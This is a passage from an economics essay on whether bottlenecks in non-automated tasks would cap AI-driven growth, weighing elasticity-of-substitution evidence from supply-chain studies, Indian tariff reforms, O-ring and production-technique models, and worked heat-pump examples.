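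This second case explains why σ falls. As remote work becomes cheaper, accounting becomes cheaper relative to bricklaying, so consumers buy more accounting and less bricklaying. At first this switching absorbs the additional remote work, and σ stays high. After consumers have given up almost all bricklaying, the economy can use more remote work only by changing the mix inside the accounting firm. Then σ falls towards 0.01, and output stops growing.

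The critic ran the model with several sets of values. Two sets have the same elasticity inside the firms and almost the same overall elasticity at the start, but their final results are very different. The lower rows of the table come from solving the critic's equations.

| | Early ceiling | Late ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Remote share of accountants' costs | 75% | 99% |
| Remote share of bricklayers' costs | 25% | 1% |
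| Elasticity between the two products for consumers | 44 | 10 |
| Elasticity between remote and in-person work in each firm | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Overall σ at the start | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| Accountants' share of all in-person work at the start | 15% | 0.5% |
| Growth in remote work before output levels off | About 4-fold | About 190-fold |
| Highest output | 2.3 | About 60 |

(The critic reports a fiftyfold rise for the late ceiling, from a step-by-step approximation.)

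The two versions end differently because accounting needs a different amount of in-person work in each. In the version with the early ceiling, accountants start with 15 per cent of all in-person work. If every bricklayer moves to the accounting firm, it can expand to about 6.8 times its initial size. Accounting was worth 34 per cent of output at the start, and consumers accept it as an almost perfect replacement for bricklaying, so total output rises to about 0.34 × 6.8, or 2.3 times its initial level. In the other version, accountants need so little in-person work that the firm can expand almost 200-fold before it has used all the in-person work available.

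An economist who measured σ at the start would get about 10 in both cases and could not tell which ceiling would eventually apply. A high elasticity today therefore does not rule out a bottleneck later. The same objection applies to *GATE* (2025), a much larger model of AI automation that uses a single constant substitution parameter for human and AI labour. *GATE* calls this quite simplified and expects the real patterns to be richer and to change over time.

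The example is much weaker as a picture of the actual economy. An elasticity of 44 between accounting and bricklaying implies, implausibly, that consumers would replace much of their bricklaying with accounting if accounting became slightly cheaper. The critic needed such a value to reproduce Barnett's high σ while keeping both firms rigid. The comparison with Barnett's forecast is also slightly inexact, because the critic intended remote work to start with 34 per cent of total cost in every version, but it starts with 42 per cent under the values for the early ceiling.

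The ceiling of 2.3 also depends on the elasticity of 0.01 inside the firms. If that elasticity were 0.29, Gosselin's shared estimate for purchased inputs, output could reach about 4 times its initial level. At 0.5, output could reach about 9 times its initial level, close to Barnett's tenfold rise.

The critic argues that bottlenecks are likely in practice, citing Atalay's estimate and a calibration by Baqaee and Farhi that sets the elasticity between purchased inputs at 0.001. This argument applies figures about supply chains to tasks within a firm. In the accounting firm, the relevant elasticity is between remote and in-person work, such as preparing a tax return and meeting the client, not between purchases such as steel and electricity. The model shows how low elasticities inside firms could produce a ceiling, but we cannot use it to determine whether those elasticities are in fact low.

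### Later versions of the dispute

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy much as Barnett does but reach a less optimistic conclusion. Their model has an intelligence sector, where AI can expand at the speed of computing, and a physical sector, which grows slowly. Kording, in *Intelligence saturation*, describes the intelligence sector as work that people can do remotely, purely by processing information. Marinescu explains in an interview with Penn Today that wages and output eventually stop rising if the sectors are complements, however much AI the economy adds, but continue to grow if the sectors are perfect substitutes. Kording considers them hard to substitute because people live in a physical world and need physical things. That is a reason to doubt an elasticity as high as 10, but it does not show whether the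 elasticity is below one, or by how much.

*The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*, posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026 by someone who has worked as a manufacturing engineer, disputes the claim that automating a share X of the economy can multiply GDP by at most 1/(1 − X). With fixed proportions, this is the ceiling when everyone displaced by automation moves to the remaining tasks. For X = 0.34, it is about 1.5. The essay argues that the limit applies only if every part of the economy has to grow together, including services such as hospitals and law firms. Automated mines and factories could grow without them by supplying one another with materials and machines, and trading with the rest of the economy only for a few things they could not make, such as computer chips.

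This resembles the late ceiling in the accountants' model. The less an expanding industry needs from people, the further it can grow, and an industry that needs nothing from them has no ceiling. A commenter replied that real industries are too interconnected to be self-sufficient. Almost all of them depend, within a few steps, on staples such as steel, concrete and copper wire, so a self-sufficient group of industries would have to be as large as the economy of a big country. The author agreed that the group would be very large and that the limit would hold at first, but expected it to disappear as machines became able to make more of their own inputs. Unlike Barnett's forecast, this argument requires AI to take over physical production as well as remote work.

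Other writers expect bottlenecks without relying on supply chains. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites work by Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, who found that uneven innovation across US sectors has slowed overall productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti use growth accounting to predict that AI will accelerate growth very slowly, although they too assume a low elasticity of substitution between tasks. If tasks combined very differently from purchased inputs, the argument from supply chains would fail, but these other reasons to expect bottlenecks would remain.

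## Whether a task behaves like a purchased input

The second premise of the supply-chain argument is that automated and non-automated tasks combine in the same way as purchased inputs. The lowest elasticity that Barnett's critic cited, 0.001, comes from *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) chose it for a model of how shocks to individual industries affect US output over one to four years. The model has industries but no tasks, so we have to decide where bookkeeping or pump fitting belongs in it before applying the 0.001 to that work.

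### Accountants on the payroll and accountants on an invoice

The model uses data on 88 US industries, excluding government, and has labour as its only factor of production. Each industry combines the goods and services it buys from other industries into a bundle, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.001. It then combines the bundle with its own labour, with an elasticity of 0.5. Consumers choose among the finished products with an elasticity of 0.9.

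A hypothetical heat-pump firm spends half its budget on wages and half on purchases. If it pays an outside firm 5 per cent of its purchasing budget to do its accounts, the model combines accounting with pumps and copper pipe in almost fixed proportions. Free and unlimited accounting would then raise the heat-pump firm's output by less than 0.01 per cent, with everything else unchanged. If an employee does the accounts, the work is part of the firm's labour, which the model treats as a single quantity, so an hour of accounting counts the same as an hour of fitting. Entering unlimited AI accounting as labour would therefore imply, absurdly, that the firm could double its output with no more pumps than before.

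Baqaee and Farhi built the model for a different purpose, which it serves well enough, but it has no elasticity between two kinds of labour in the same firm. The 0.001 cannot be used as that elasticity because it describes how purchased goods combine with one another.

The value is also only loosely based on measurement. Baqaee and Farhi had no estimates for individual industries, so they gave every industry the same elasticities. They chose 0.001 to match Atalay's estimates, which were slightly negative and too imprecise to distinguish 0.001 from 0.1. As a check, they compared how much industries' sales shares fluctuate in the model and in the data. On their measure, the yearly fluctuation is 0.13 in the data and 0.115 in the model. The model's figure drops to 0.068 if they raise the elasticity between purchases to 0.2 and the one between purchases and labour to 0.6. This supports low elasticities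 as a group, but not 0.001 in particular, provided that workers cannot change industry and that productivity changes cause all the fluctuation.

A defender of the analogy could reply that an installation needs the same accounts whoever employs the accountant. Jones (2010) argues similarly in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* that a carmaker that owns its steel mill and rubber plant still needs steel, rubber and spark plugs in the right place at the right time. Jones therefore treats the boundary of the firm as largely a matter of measurement. That seems right, but it means we should compare in-house accounting with bought-in accounting, not with bought-in steel. Legal services, insurance, transport and postage all fall into a category that makes up about a sixth of what German manufacturers buy, according to Mertens and Schoefer (2024) in *From Labor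 to Intermediates*. Materials, energy and components make up two-thirds, so an elasticity averaged over all purchases mostly describes materials.

### Replacing employees with purchases

Mertens and Schoefer also estimated how well purchased inputs replace a firm's own workers, using data on German manufacturing firms from 1995 to 2017. When a firm's output grew by 10 per cent over four years, its purchases grew by about 10 per cent but its workforce grew by only about 5 per cent, and labour's share of its costs fell.

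They attribute the shift to labour becoming more expensive as a firm grows, probably because the firm has to offer higher wages to attract more people. If labour and purchases were complements, labour's share of cost would have risen as labour became relatively expensive. To estimate σ, Mertens and Schoefer measured how much a further 1 per cent of each input adds to output, and how this changes with the firm's mix of inputs. Simple regressions gave estimates between 1.8 and 2.7. When they used only the growth that came from foreign demand for a firm's products, they obtained 3.8 to 4.2.

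These values are far above the elasticity of 0.5 that Baqaee and Farhi use between purchases and labour. Some of the gap is probably due to differences in what is being compared. In the earlier studies that Mertens and Schoefer review, elasticities are usually higher between purchases and labour alone than between purchases and a combination of labour and capital. The German estimates also depend on a fitted production function, although the shift away from labour is visible in the raw cost shares.

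Mertens and Schoefer point out that purchases include services and unfinished products. A manufacturer that stops welding its own frames and buys them ready-made replaces labour with a purchase, but each machine still has one frame. The substitution takes place within a task, as it does when AI takes over from a human accountant, and the ratio of frames to motors can stay fixed. An elasticity of 2 or 4 therefore does not mean that a heat-pump firm can replace its fitters with extra pumps.

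The German evidence therefore counts against any general claim that firms use purchased inputs and their own labour in fixed proportions. It does not show how well one task, such as accounting, can replace another, such as fitting.

### Losing an input and having plenty of it

Even if tasks did combine like car parts, a large shortage and a large abundance would affect output very differently, though small changes have effects of the same size in both directions. Under Charles Hulten's 1978 theorem, if a producer in an efficient economy becomes 1 per cent more productive, total output rises by 1 per cent times the producer's sales as a share of GDP. Walmart and US electricity producers each have sales of about 4 per cent of GDP, so a 1 per cent change in the productivity of either should move GDP by about 0.04 per cent, whatever the elasticities.

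Few people would expect the loss of half the country's electricity to do no more harm than the loss of half of Walmart. Baqaee and Farhi extend Hulten's theorem to larger changes by taking into account that sales shares move. Baumol's effect also works in reverse: a complement that becomes scarce takes a growing share of spending, so each further loss does more damage. In the simplest case, where workers cannot move between uses, their second-order result is

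change in log Y ≈ λx + ½λ(1 − λ)(1 − 1/σ)x²

where x is the change in the logarithm of the input and λ is its initial share of cost. The first term is Hulten's theorem. The second is negative whenever σ is below one, whether the input grows or shrinks, because x is squared.

The next table applies this formula to an input with a 5 per cent share of cost and σ = 0.1, holding all other inputs fixed. The last column gives the exact result from the CES function.

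| Change in the input | Output, by Hulten's theorem | Output, with the second-order term | Output, by the CES function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | −3.4% | −13% | −31% |
| Cut by 10% | −0.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% |
| Raised by 10% | +0.5% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
| Doubled | +3.5% | −6.6% | +0.6% |
| Unlimited | No limit | Not defined | +0.6% |

Losing half of the input costs more than fifty times as much as an unlimited supply of it would add. (The 6.6 per cent fall from doubling an input is impossible in practice. It appears because the second-order formula is accurate only for fairly small changes.)

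The oil crises of the 1970s show the harmful side of this asymmetry. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that world oil production fell about 13 per cent below its trend between 1973 and 1980. Crude oil was worth 1.8 per cent of world GDP in 1972, so Hulten's theorem implies a loss of 0.23 per cent of output. But oil's share had risen to 7.6 per cent by 1979, and using the average of the two shares raises the estimated loss to 0.61 per cent. In their model of the US economy, a large fall in productivity in oil and gas reduces output far more than the same fall in retail trade, which has similar sales, because nearly every industry needs oil and an economy cannot quickly produce more of it by moving workers or materials.

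Jones applies the same contrast to AI. Weak links delay the economic benefits of AI, but someone who used AI to hack the financial system could do great harm by damaging only one link.

Such large losses depend on workers being unable to move between activities, as well as on fixed proportions. Baqaee and Farhi show that workers who can move freely go to whichever activity has become the bottleneck. In the 5 per cent example, if the people who make the input become half as productive but others can join them, output falls by 4.6 per cent instead of 31 per cent. If their productivity becomes unlimited and they can all do other work, output rises by 5.9 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. Baqaee and Farhi consider immobile labour more realistic for the short run and free movement more realistic for the medium and long run. They warn that inferring effects on the whole economy from estimates for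 individual producers can be hazardous, partly because those effects depend on how freely workers can move.

The result also depends on how broadly we define an input. Baqaee and Farhi note that different industries' products are mostly complements, while those of firms within an industry are mostly substitutes. An accounting firm that automates its work can take over its rivals' clients, so its productivity gain spreads. Once all accounting is automated, no rivals are left to displace, and further gains have to come from combining accounts with other kinds of work.

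For long-run growth, Baqaee and Farhi use the observed changes in US industries' sales shares between 1948 and 2014 instead of the 0.001. Total factor productivity grew by 68 per cent over that period, but would have grown by 87 per cent if every industry had kept its 1948 share. The difference of 19 percentage points reflects both Baumol's effect and people buying different things as they become richer. Together they reduced growth considerably, by about a fifth, but did not cap it. Most industries' productivity diverged far less over those years than the 100-fold or 1,000-fold growth in remote work that Barnett considered, so the drag from AI could be larger.

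### The case for treating tasks like parts

The best-known model in which tasks are as indispensable as parts is in Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. O-rings are rubber seals, and the failure of one destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, making a product takes a fixed number of tasks, n. Each worker has a skill level q, the share of the product's value that is expected to survive that worker's task. Leaving capital aside, expected output is

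Y = nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is output per worker when nobody makes mistakes. With ten tasks and q = 0.95 in each, the product keeps 60 per cent of its potential value on average. If machines performed nine of the tasks perfectly, it would keep 95 per cent, and nothing more the machines did could raise that figure. Quantity cannot make up for quality either. In one of Kremer's examples, a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

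The remaining worker also becomes more valuable as the other tasks improve. Raising the quality of the tenth task from 0.90 to 0.95 adds about 3 percentage points of value when the other nine are at 0.95, and 5 points when they are perfect. A heat-pump firm, for example, loses more from a badly connected pump when its paperwork is flawless than when the paperwork has errors.

Kremer assumed this production function and showed that it fits several facts about wages and firms. For instance, secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, as they would if firms matched skilled workers with one another. He acknowledged that each of these facts could have other causes. His model therefore makes it plausible that some tasks are strict complements, but it does not measure an elasticity between tasks. Kremer also allowed firms to choose processes with more or fewer tasks,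 so n is fixed only for a given technology.

Jones extended the idea from a single product to a whole economy. In his account, a textile producer needs raw materials, knitting machines, trained workers, electricity, security, business licences and knowledge of how to make the cloth. Some of these inputs are not physical goods, but a serious failure in any of them can stop production. Jones and Tonetti took the term "weak links", which they apply to tasks, from this work and Kremer's. In lecture slides on AI, Jones gives the O-ring, supply chains during the Covid-19 pandemic and the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML as examples of weak links. These examples illustrate what happens when something essential fails or runs short, but they do not show how much a firm gains when something essential becomes almost free.

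In the 2010 model, Jones set the elasticity between purchased inputs at 0.5, which he described as halfway between fixed proportions and Cobb-Douglas, and noted that its value is not well established in the literature. He also found that weak links did less damage than he had expected. Suppose a product needs ten tasks in fixed proportions, and workers are ten times as productive in nine of them as in the tenth. With equal numbers of people in every task, the slow task limits output to 1. If people move to where they are needed, most end up in the slow task, and output rises to 5.3.

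This movement makes σ less important in Jones's results. In his main scenario, purchased inputs widen the income gap between rich and poor countries by a factor of 5.5 when σ is one and 6.8 when proportions are almost fixed.

Some tasks are probably needed in fixed proportion to output, as car parts are. If the law requires a qualified engineer to approve every installation, or a pharmacist to check every prescription, no amount of other work can replace that step. The same is true of safety checks that a firm would not dare to skip. But firms pay for an engineer's hours, and the hours per approval can change. If AI prepares the documents and the engineer needs twenty minutes instead of an hour, the same engineer can approve three times as many installations. A carmaker, by contrast, always needs one steering wheel per car. For σ to be close to zero across the economy, most of the remaining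 human work would have to resemble an approval that always takes an hour.

### Extrapolating over a thousandfold change

σ matters far more for a thousandfold change than for the small changes economists use to estimate it. The next table shows the difference, again for an input that makes up 5 per cent of cost, with all other inputs fixed.

| σ | Gain in output from 10% more of the input | From 100 times as much | From 10,000 times as much |
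|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.46% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| 1 | 0.48% | 26% | 58% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 110% | 3,400% |

When the input increases by 10 per cent, the output gains at σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 differ by only 0.03 percentage points. At 10,000 times the input, output rises by about 5 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 35-fold at σ = 2. Over small changes, spending shares differ more clearly than output does, so economists can still estimate σ from the shares.

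A made-up example shows how such an estimate can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose that installing a heat pump takes $1,900 of fitters' time and $100 of office work, in fixed proportions. In a second method, the office plans every cut and joint in advance, which takes fifty times as much office work and saves a fifth of the fitters' time. At present prices this method costs $6,520 per installation instead of $2,000, so nobody uses it. An economist who observed the firm while the price of office work moved up and down by 30 per cent would correctly conclude that σ was zero. But once the price of office work falls below about 8 per cent of its original level, the second method becomes cheaper. The same fitters can then install 25 per cent more pumps, while a CES function with σ at zero predicts no gain.

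The error can also go the other way, as in the accountants and bricklayers model, where σ starts near 10 and falls almost to zero.

Jones and Tonetti also point out that when tasks are complements, adding a new one can easily reduce output, because production then has one more task that can hold it back. They therefore keep the list of tasks fixed and treat inventions as better ways of doing old tasks, so a GPS-guided tractor is a new way to till the soil. They considered letting people also invent new goods that need new tasks, but left this for later research because it would greatly complicate the model. As a result, their forecasts include cheaper ways of doing existing work but not new goods that cheap AI work might make worthwhile.

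*AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the elasticity between labour and AI from firms' costs instead of assuming a constant. Using AI for a task often involves a fixed cost, such as training or fine-tuning a model, and a cost per use. A workshop that inspects a few hundred parts a year may keep a human inspector, while a large factory can spread the cost of training over millions of parts. AI's advantage over people therefore depends on the scale of the task, and in such an economic model, an elasticity estimated at one scale need not hold at another. The paper applies its model to computer vision, with costs based on a fine-tuning experiment.

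## How substitution changes with the time allowed to adjust

The third premise of the supply-chain argument holds only if an elasticity of substitution that is near zero in the months after a disaster stays near zero over the years that automation takes. The Tōhoku estimates cover six months, and the US industry estimates cover one year. A heat-pump firm that cannot change how it works within a month may well do so within ten years.

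### Seven years of changing prices in India

The best long-run evidence on purchased inputs comes from India. After a balance-of-payments crisis in 1991, the government had to seek help from the International Monetary Fund, which required reform in return. Average import tariffs fell from about 80 per cent to 30 per cent by 1997. Tariffs varied widely across goods at the start but ended up near the same level, so the cuts changed relative prices a lot. The reform also came too suddenly for industries to lobby much.

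Peter and Ruane (2022), in *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability*, compared what 5,150 Indian factories bought in 1989 and 1996. They sorted materials into eight categories, such as metals, chemicals, textiles, and wood and paper. A tariff cut of 10 percentage points lowered a good's domestic price by about 1.3 per cent. Factories bought different products within each category, so the tariff cuts changed relative prices between categories, for example between metals and chemicals, more for some factories than for others.

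The estimated elasticity of substitution between the eight categories is 3.1, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.8 to 4.4. Suppose a factory spends equally on two materials, and one becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to the other. If the factory had to use them in fixed proportions, the more expensive material's share of spending would rise from 50 to 52 per cent. At an elasticity of 3.1, it would fall to 45 per cent.

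Broader groups of inputs were much harder to substitute, even over seven years. The elasticity was 0.4 between energy, materials and services, and 0.6 between all purchased inputs and the combination of labour and capital. These inputs are probably complements, but the evidence is less firm than for the materials because both confidence intervals extend above 1, to about 1.2.

The estimate of 3.1 could be too high if Indian producers responded to foreign competition by improving their goods and the price index missed some of the improvement. Prices would then have truly fallen by more than the index measured. In Peter and Ruane's simulations, the elasticity would still be 2.4 if the missed improvement were half as large as the measured price response. They also tested different elasticities in a model of the whole Indian economy. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in employment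 across manufacturing industries was 0.66 with an elasticity of 3 between materials and 0.13 with an elasticity of 0.1.

Time explains only part of the difference between India's 3.1 and the US estimates of 0.1 to 0.4. Atalay and Gosselin measured substitution among all purchases, including energy and services, so the closer comparison may be the Indian estimate of 0.4 between energy, materials and services, which is close to Gosselin's single-year median of 0.42. Time does seem to matter for materials, however. *Intermediate Input Substitutability* (Peter and Ruane, 2026), a newer version of the Indian study, reports much lower elasticities over shorter periods and for temporary price changes.

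Different materials can often serve the same purpose. A factory can replace cardboard packaging with plastic, but cardboard cannot replace the electricity that runs its machines. Writing quotes and fitting pumps serve different purposes, so they are more like electricity and cardboard than two kinds of packaging. An elasticity of 3 is therefore no better a guide to tasks than the 0.1 from the supply-chain studies.

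The Indian factories may also have changed what they made. Peter and Ruane kept only factories that stayed in the same narrow industry, such as woollen carpets, but a factory could still have switched from plain to coloured carpets. An alternative version of their model gives similar results for the whole economy, even though every product uses inputs in fixed proportions and firms adapt only by switching products. A heat-pump firm could likewise keep the proportions fixed for each kind of job and take on more of the jobs that need little fitting.

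Studies of international trade disagree about how long such adjustment takes. Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar find that a tariff that makes imports 1 per cent more expensive reduces them by 0.76 per cent in the following year and by 1.75 to 2.25 per cent in the long run, after seven to ten years. *The dynamics of trade elasticity* (2025) puts the short-run response to trade-war tariffs at 1.4 per cent and the long-run response at 3.7 per cent, with most of the adjustment complete after about 15 months. One explanation it offers is that firms thought the tariffs were temporary and quickly left the affected suppliers. Peter and Ruane, by contrast, expect firms to respond less to temporary price changes. Both could be right, because switching suppliers is easier to reverse than rebuilding a production line.

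*Dynamic Adjustment to Trade Shocks* models the elasticity at any moment as a weighted average of a short-run and a long-run value, with the weight on the short-run value shrinking at a constant rate. Suppose σ between two inputs starts at 0.2 and a quarter of the remaining gap closes each year, so that 90 per cent of the adjustment takes eight years. σ passes one after little more than a year if the long-run value is 3.1, but stays below one if it is 0.4. Whether output faces a permanent ceiling therefore depends less on the speed of adjustment than on the long-run value.

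### Choosing among techniques

Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, explains why substitution gets easier with time by treating each production technique as an idea. A technique works well only with roughly the mix of inputs it was designed for, so a firm that knows only one technique can hardly substitute one input for another. Over time the firm can discover or adopt techniques designed for other mixes. The long-run elasticity therefore depends on which techniques exist, even if each one allows no substitution. In the related putty-clay models, the short-run rigidity comes from equipment. A firm can choose among many combinations of workers and machinery before it buys a machine but cannot change the combination afterwards.

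Suppose now that the heat-pump firm from the previous section, which could save fitting time by planning each installation in advance, knows four ways to install a pump. Each method takes a fixed number of hours of fitting and of office work. An hour of fitting always costs $40, while the price of office work falls.

| Price of an hour of office work | Hours of fitting and office work in the cheapest method | Cost per installation | Cost if the firm keeps its original method | Office work's share of cost |
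|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 20 and 2 | $900 | $900 | 11% |
| $20 | 16 and 6 | $760 | $840 | 16% |
| $5 | 13 and 16 | $600 | $810 | 13% |
| $1 | 11 and 40 | $480 | $802 | 8% |
| $0.10 | 11 and 40 | $444 | $800 | 1% |

While the firm keeps to one method, σ is zero. But as the price of office work falls from $50 to $1, the firm switches methods and comes to use 36 times as much office work per hour of fitting, so σ is about 0.9 over that range. Below $1 it has no other method to switch to, and σ is zero again. The same fitters can then install 1.8 times as many pumps as before, and even cheaper office work cannot raise that number. Substitution here depends as much on the range of known techniques as on the time available.

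Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, derives the long-run elasticity for a particular collection of techniques. Each technique turns K units of capital and L workers into output equal to the smaller of bK and aL. Researchers discover techniques at random, drawing a and b from separate Pareto distributions, in which very high values are rare but always possible. The probability that a exceeds a given level is proportional to that level raised to the power −u, and for b the power is −v.

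To produce more than Y, a technique needs b to be above Y/K and a to be above Y/L. The chance of both is proportional to K^v × L^u × Y^−(u + v). If researchers have made N attempts at finding techniques, the best one produces an average output proportional to

(N × K^v × L^u)^(1/(u + v))

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, so the long-run elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one, even though no single technique allows any substitution. Hendrik Houthakker had already shown in 1955 that many producers with fixed proportions can together behave like a Cobb-Douglas function. In a simulation with 300 random techniques, Jones got a capital exponent of 0.336, close to the one-third that the formula gives for u = 4 and v = 2.

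The long-run elasticity of exactly one depends on a and b being independent. If they are correlated, it can exceed one. The Pareto distribution also assumes that a far better technique can always be found, which seems more plausible for software than for carrying a heavy pump up a staircase. Finding more techniques by itself raises output from the same capital and labour, but with strongly diminishing returns. With u = 4 and v = 2, a thousand times as many attempts would raise output about threefold.

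Jones wanted a long-run elasticity of one because it fits the history of capital and labour. Machinery has become much cheaper relative to other goods, but capital's share of US income rose slightly, from 31 per cent in 1960 to 34 per cent in 1996. If the long-run elasticity were well below one and the list of automated tasks had not changed, cheaper machinery should have reduced that share.

The task model in the first section fits the same history even though its tasks remain strong complements, because continued automation sustains capital's share. Jones and Tonetti therefore use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, even over decades. Evidence that capital and labour become easier to substitute over time does not show that tasks also become easier to substitute for one another.

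Researchers in Jones's model find techniques at random, whereas in theories of directed technical change, which Daron Acemoglu developed from work of the 1960s, researchers choose which input to make more productive. When inputs are complements, the scarce one accounts for most of the cost, so making it more productive saves the most money. If human tasks account for 95 per cent of a firm's costs and automated tasks for 5 per cent, using 1 per cent less human work saves 19 times as much as using 1 per cent less automated work.

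John Hassler, Per Krusell and Conny Olovsson found that the US economy could barely replace energy with capital and labour in the short run. But energy-saving technology began to improve much faster when oil prices rose in the 1970s, which made substitution considerably easier in the long run.

Jones criticises the stronger claim that in the long run technical progress makes only labour more productive, not capital. The falling price of computers and other equipment suggests that much technical progress has improved machines. Acemoglu's version also needs the relative cost of labour-improving and capital-improving research to change at exactly the right rate. The energy example requires only the weaker claim that a high cost attracts research, which neither objection rules out.

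### Complements for decades

Jones and Tonetti's evidence that complementarity can last is that the share of US business income going to computers fell from 4.3 to 3.0 per cent after 2000, while computing power rose sharply. The share fell even though firms had a quarter of a century to find uses for cheap computing. If the long-run elasticity of substitution were 3, it would have risen a lot.

But computers' share fell only a little for such a large change in price. Suppose the price of computing relative to other inputs fell to a hundredth of its initial level, a decline of about 17 per cent a year over 25 years. In a CES function with σ = 0.3, computers' share would have dropped from 4.3 to about 0.2 per cent. The fall to 3.0 per cent implies a σ of about 0.92, or 0.84 if the price fell only to a tenth.

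Jones and Tonetti can reconcile the small fall in computing's income share with their σ of 0.3 because, in their account, firms also gave computers new tasks, which raised spending on them. An economist who assumed no new tasks would conclude from the same data that computing and other inputs are only slightly complementary. We cannot determine from the income share alone which account is right. On either account, firms responded to cheap computing over 25 years much more flexibly than they could have with a fixed set of tasks and a σ of 0.3.

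Uneven progress can also hold back growth by slowing innovation. In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) give the example that better engine software and safety sensors do not produce a good electric car if batteries remain heavy and slow to charge. To see how common this is, they studied 462 US manufacturing industries in five-year periods from 1977 to 2007. They compared each industry's growth in total factor productivity with the average and variance of that growth among its suppliers. The variance measures how unevenly the suppliers advanced.

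Productivity grew more slowly in industries whose suppliers progressed more unevenly, even when average supplier growth was the same. Doubling the variance was associated with about 0.9 percentage points less productivity growth over five years, half the average industry's growth of 1.8 per cent. Faster progress among the most backward suppliers helped an industry, but faster progress among the most advanced slowed it down if the average stayed the same.

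The variance of productivity growth across manufacturing industries roughly tripled after the mid-1970s, largely because productivity grew faster in electronics and computers than in other industries. The estimates imply that manufacturing productivity would have grown about twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if suppliers' productivity had grown as evenly as it did in 1977–87.

A common cause, such as a new technology that affects both an industry and its suppliers, could have produced the same pattern. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of supplier growth predicted by productivity in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and got nearly the same estimate. Uneven future growth among suppliers did not predict slower growth today, which also suggests that the link is not spurious. Patents show a similar pattern. The researchers still call the size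 of the effect on the national slowdown suggestive and far from definitive.

The model combines purchased inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function, which sets σ to one, so none of this is an estimate of σ. The complementarity is in how quickly an industry innovates. An economy could therefore substitute fairly easily among existing inputs and still grow slowly because one essential technology lags.

The estimates also do not extend to very rapid progress. Suppose a supplier that accounts for 5 per cent of an industry's costs improves while all the others stand still. The fitted equation predicts the largest benefit to the industry, about 1.2 percentage points of productivity growth, when the supplier improves by a little under 60 per cent in five years. Beyond that, it predicts that further progress will reduce the industry's growth. This cannot be right, since a better input never does harm in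 the model behind the equation. The evidence supports the claim that lopsided progress brings smaller gains, but it cannot be used to predict the effect of a hundredfold improvement in one input.

### If AI advances within a few years

If AI took over most office work within three years, firms would have less than half as long to adjust as the Indian factories had. A forecaster could reasonably argue for using the short-run elasticity in that case, because the long-run value reflects adjustments that firms would not yet have had time to make.

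In Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that AI could also shorten the adjustment. He considers AI research, which combines thinking with computing power for experiments, and supposes that millions of AI researchers arrive while the supply of chips stays the same. Progress speeds up little at first. But following Jones, he expects the researchers to find ways of working that make better use of plentiful thinking, which would bring σ close to one. He argues that this reorganisation could take days or weeks instead of years or decades, because AI systems think so fast.

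For AI research, that is a plausible estimate of how long it takes to change working methods. Researchers could rewrite their code and choose different experiments without waiting for new equipment. But they would still need to run experiments on the same scarce chips to find out which new methods work. Fast thinking also does not guarantee that σ will end up close to one, because Jones's result concerns capital and labour and depends on how good the undiscovered techniques are.

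Reorganising a factory involves much more physical work. Acemoglu and colleagues cite the historian Paul David's argument that electrifying American industry raised productivity only after considerable delays. To benefit fully from electric motors, manufacturers had to rearrange factories built around a central steam engine. Better plans would have helped, but people would still have had to move the machines and put up new buildings.

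Suppose a manufacturer needs eight months to design a new production line, ten months to build and install it, four months to obtain permits and two months to train the staff, with each step following the last. If AI cuts the design work to a week, the project still takes a little over 16 months instead of 24. Tasks that AI cannot do limit how quickly the firm can reorganise, just as they limit how much it can produce.

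AI could shorten some of the other steps too. If permits are slow because officials have a backlog of applications, AI that helps the officials could save months, but it couldn't shorten a 60-day period that the law gives neighbours to object. AI could give every fitter individual instruction and guidance on the job, but the fitters would still need time to practise with their hands. If thousands of firms reorganised at once, they would compete for the same builders and equipment makers, which could slow each project.

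But firms reorganise sooner when they have more to gain. Suppose the heat-pump firm installs 500 pumps a year and must spend $100,000 on retraining and new software to change its method. If the price of office work falls from $50 to $30 an hour, the best alternative method saves $40 per installation, and the firm recovers its money in five years. At $1 an hour, the method saves $322 per installation, and the firm recovers its money in less than eight months. Estimates from modest price changes may therefore understate how quickly firms would respond to AI that is almost free. New firms could respond faster still, because they have no old method to abandon.

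Slow adjustment delays the gains from automation without necessarily reducing them. In the heat-pump example, the firm can eventually install 1.8 times as many pumps with the same fitters. If it gets there in three years, output grows by about 22 per cent a year, and if it takes ten, by about 6 per cent. A low short-run elasticity can therefore keep growth well below the explosive threshold for years, but it does not imply that output will stay under a low ceiling.

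## Redesigning work around tasks that are not automated

A firm can change its list of tasks much more easily than a carmaker can change the list of parts in a car. The firm can drop a step, merge two steps, change their order, or standardise its product so that a step takes less time. A plant that runs out of steering wheels cannot redesign the car by the end of the week. Carmakers do reduce the number of parts, but usually only with a new model, and every car of that model then needs all the parts on the new list. An elasticity near zero between car parts therefore reflects the design of the product, while the same elasticity between tasks would reflect how firms currently organise their work.

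### A process with two human steps

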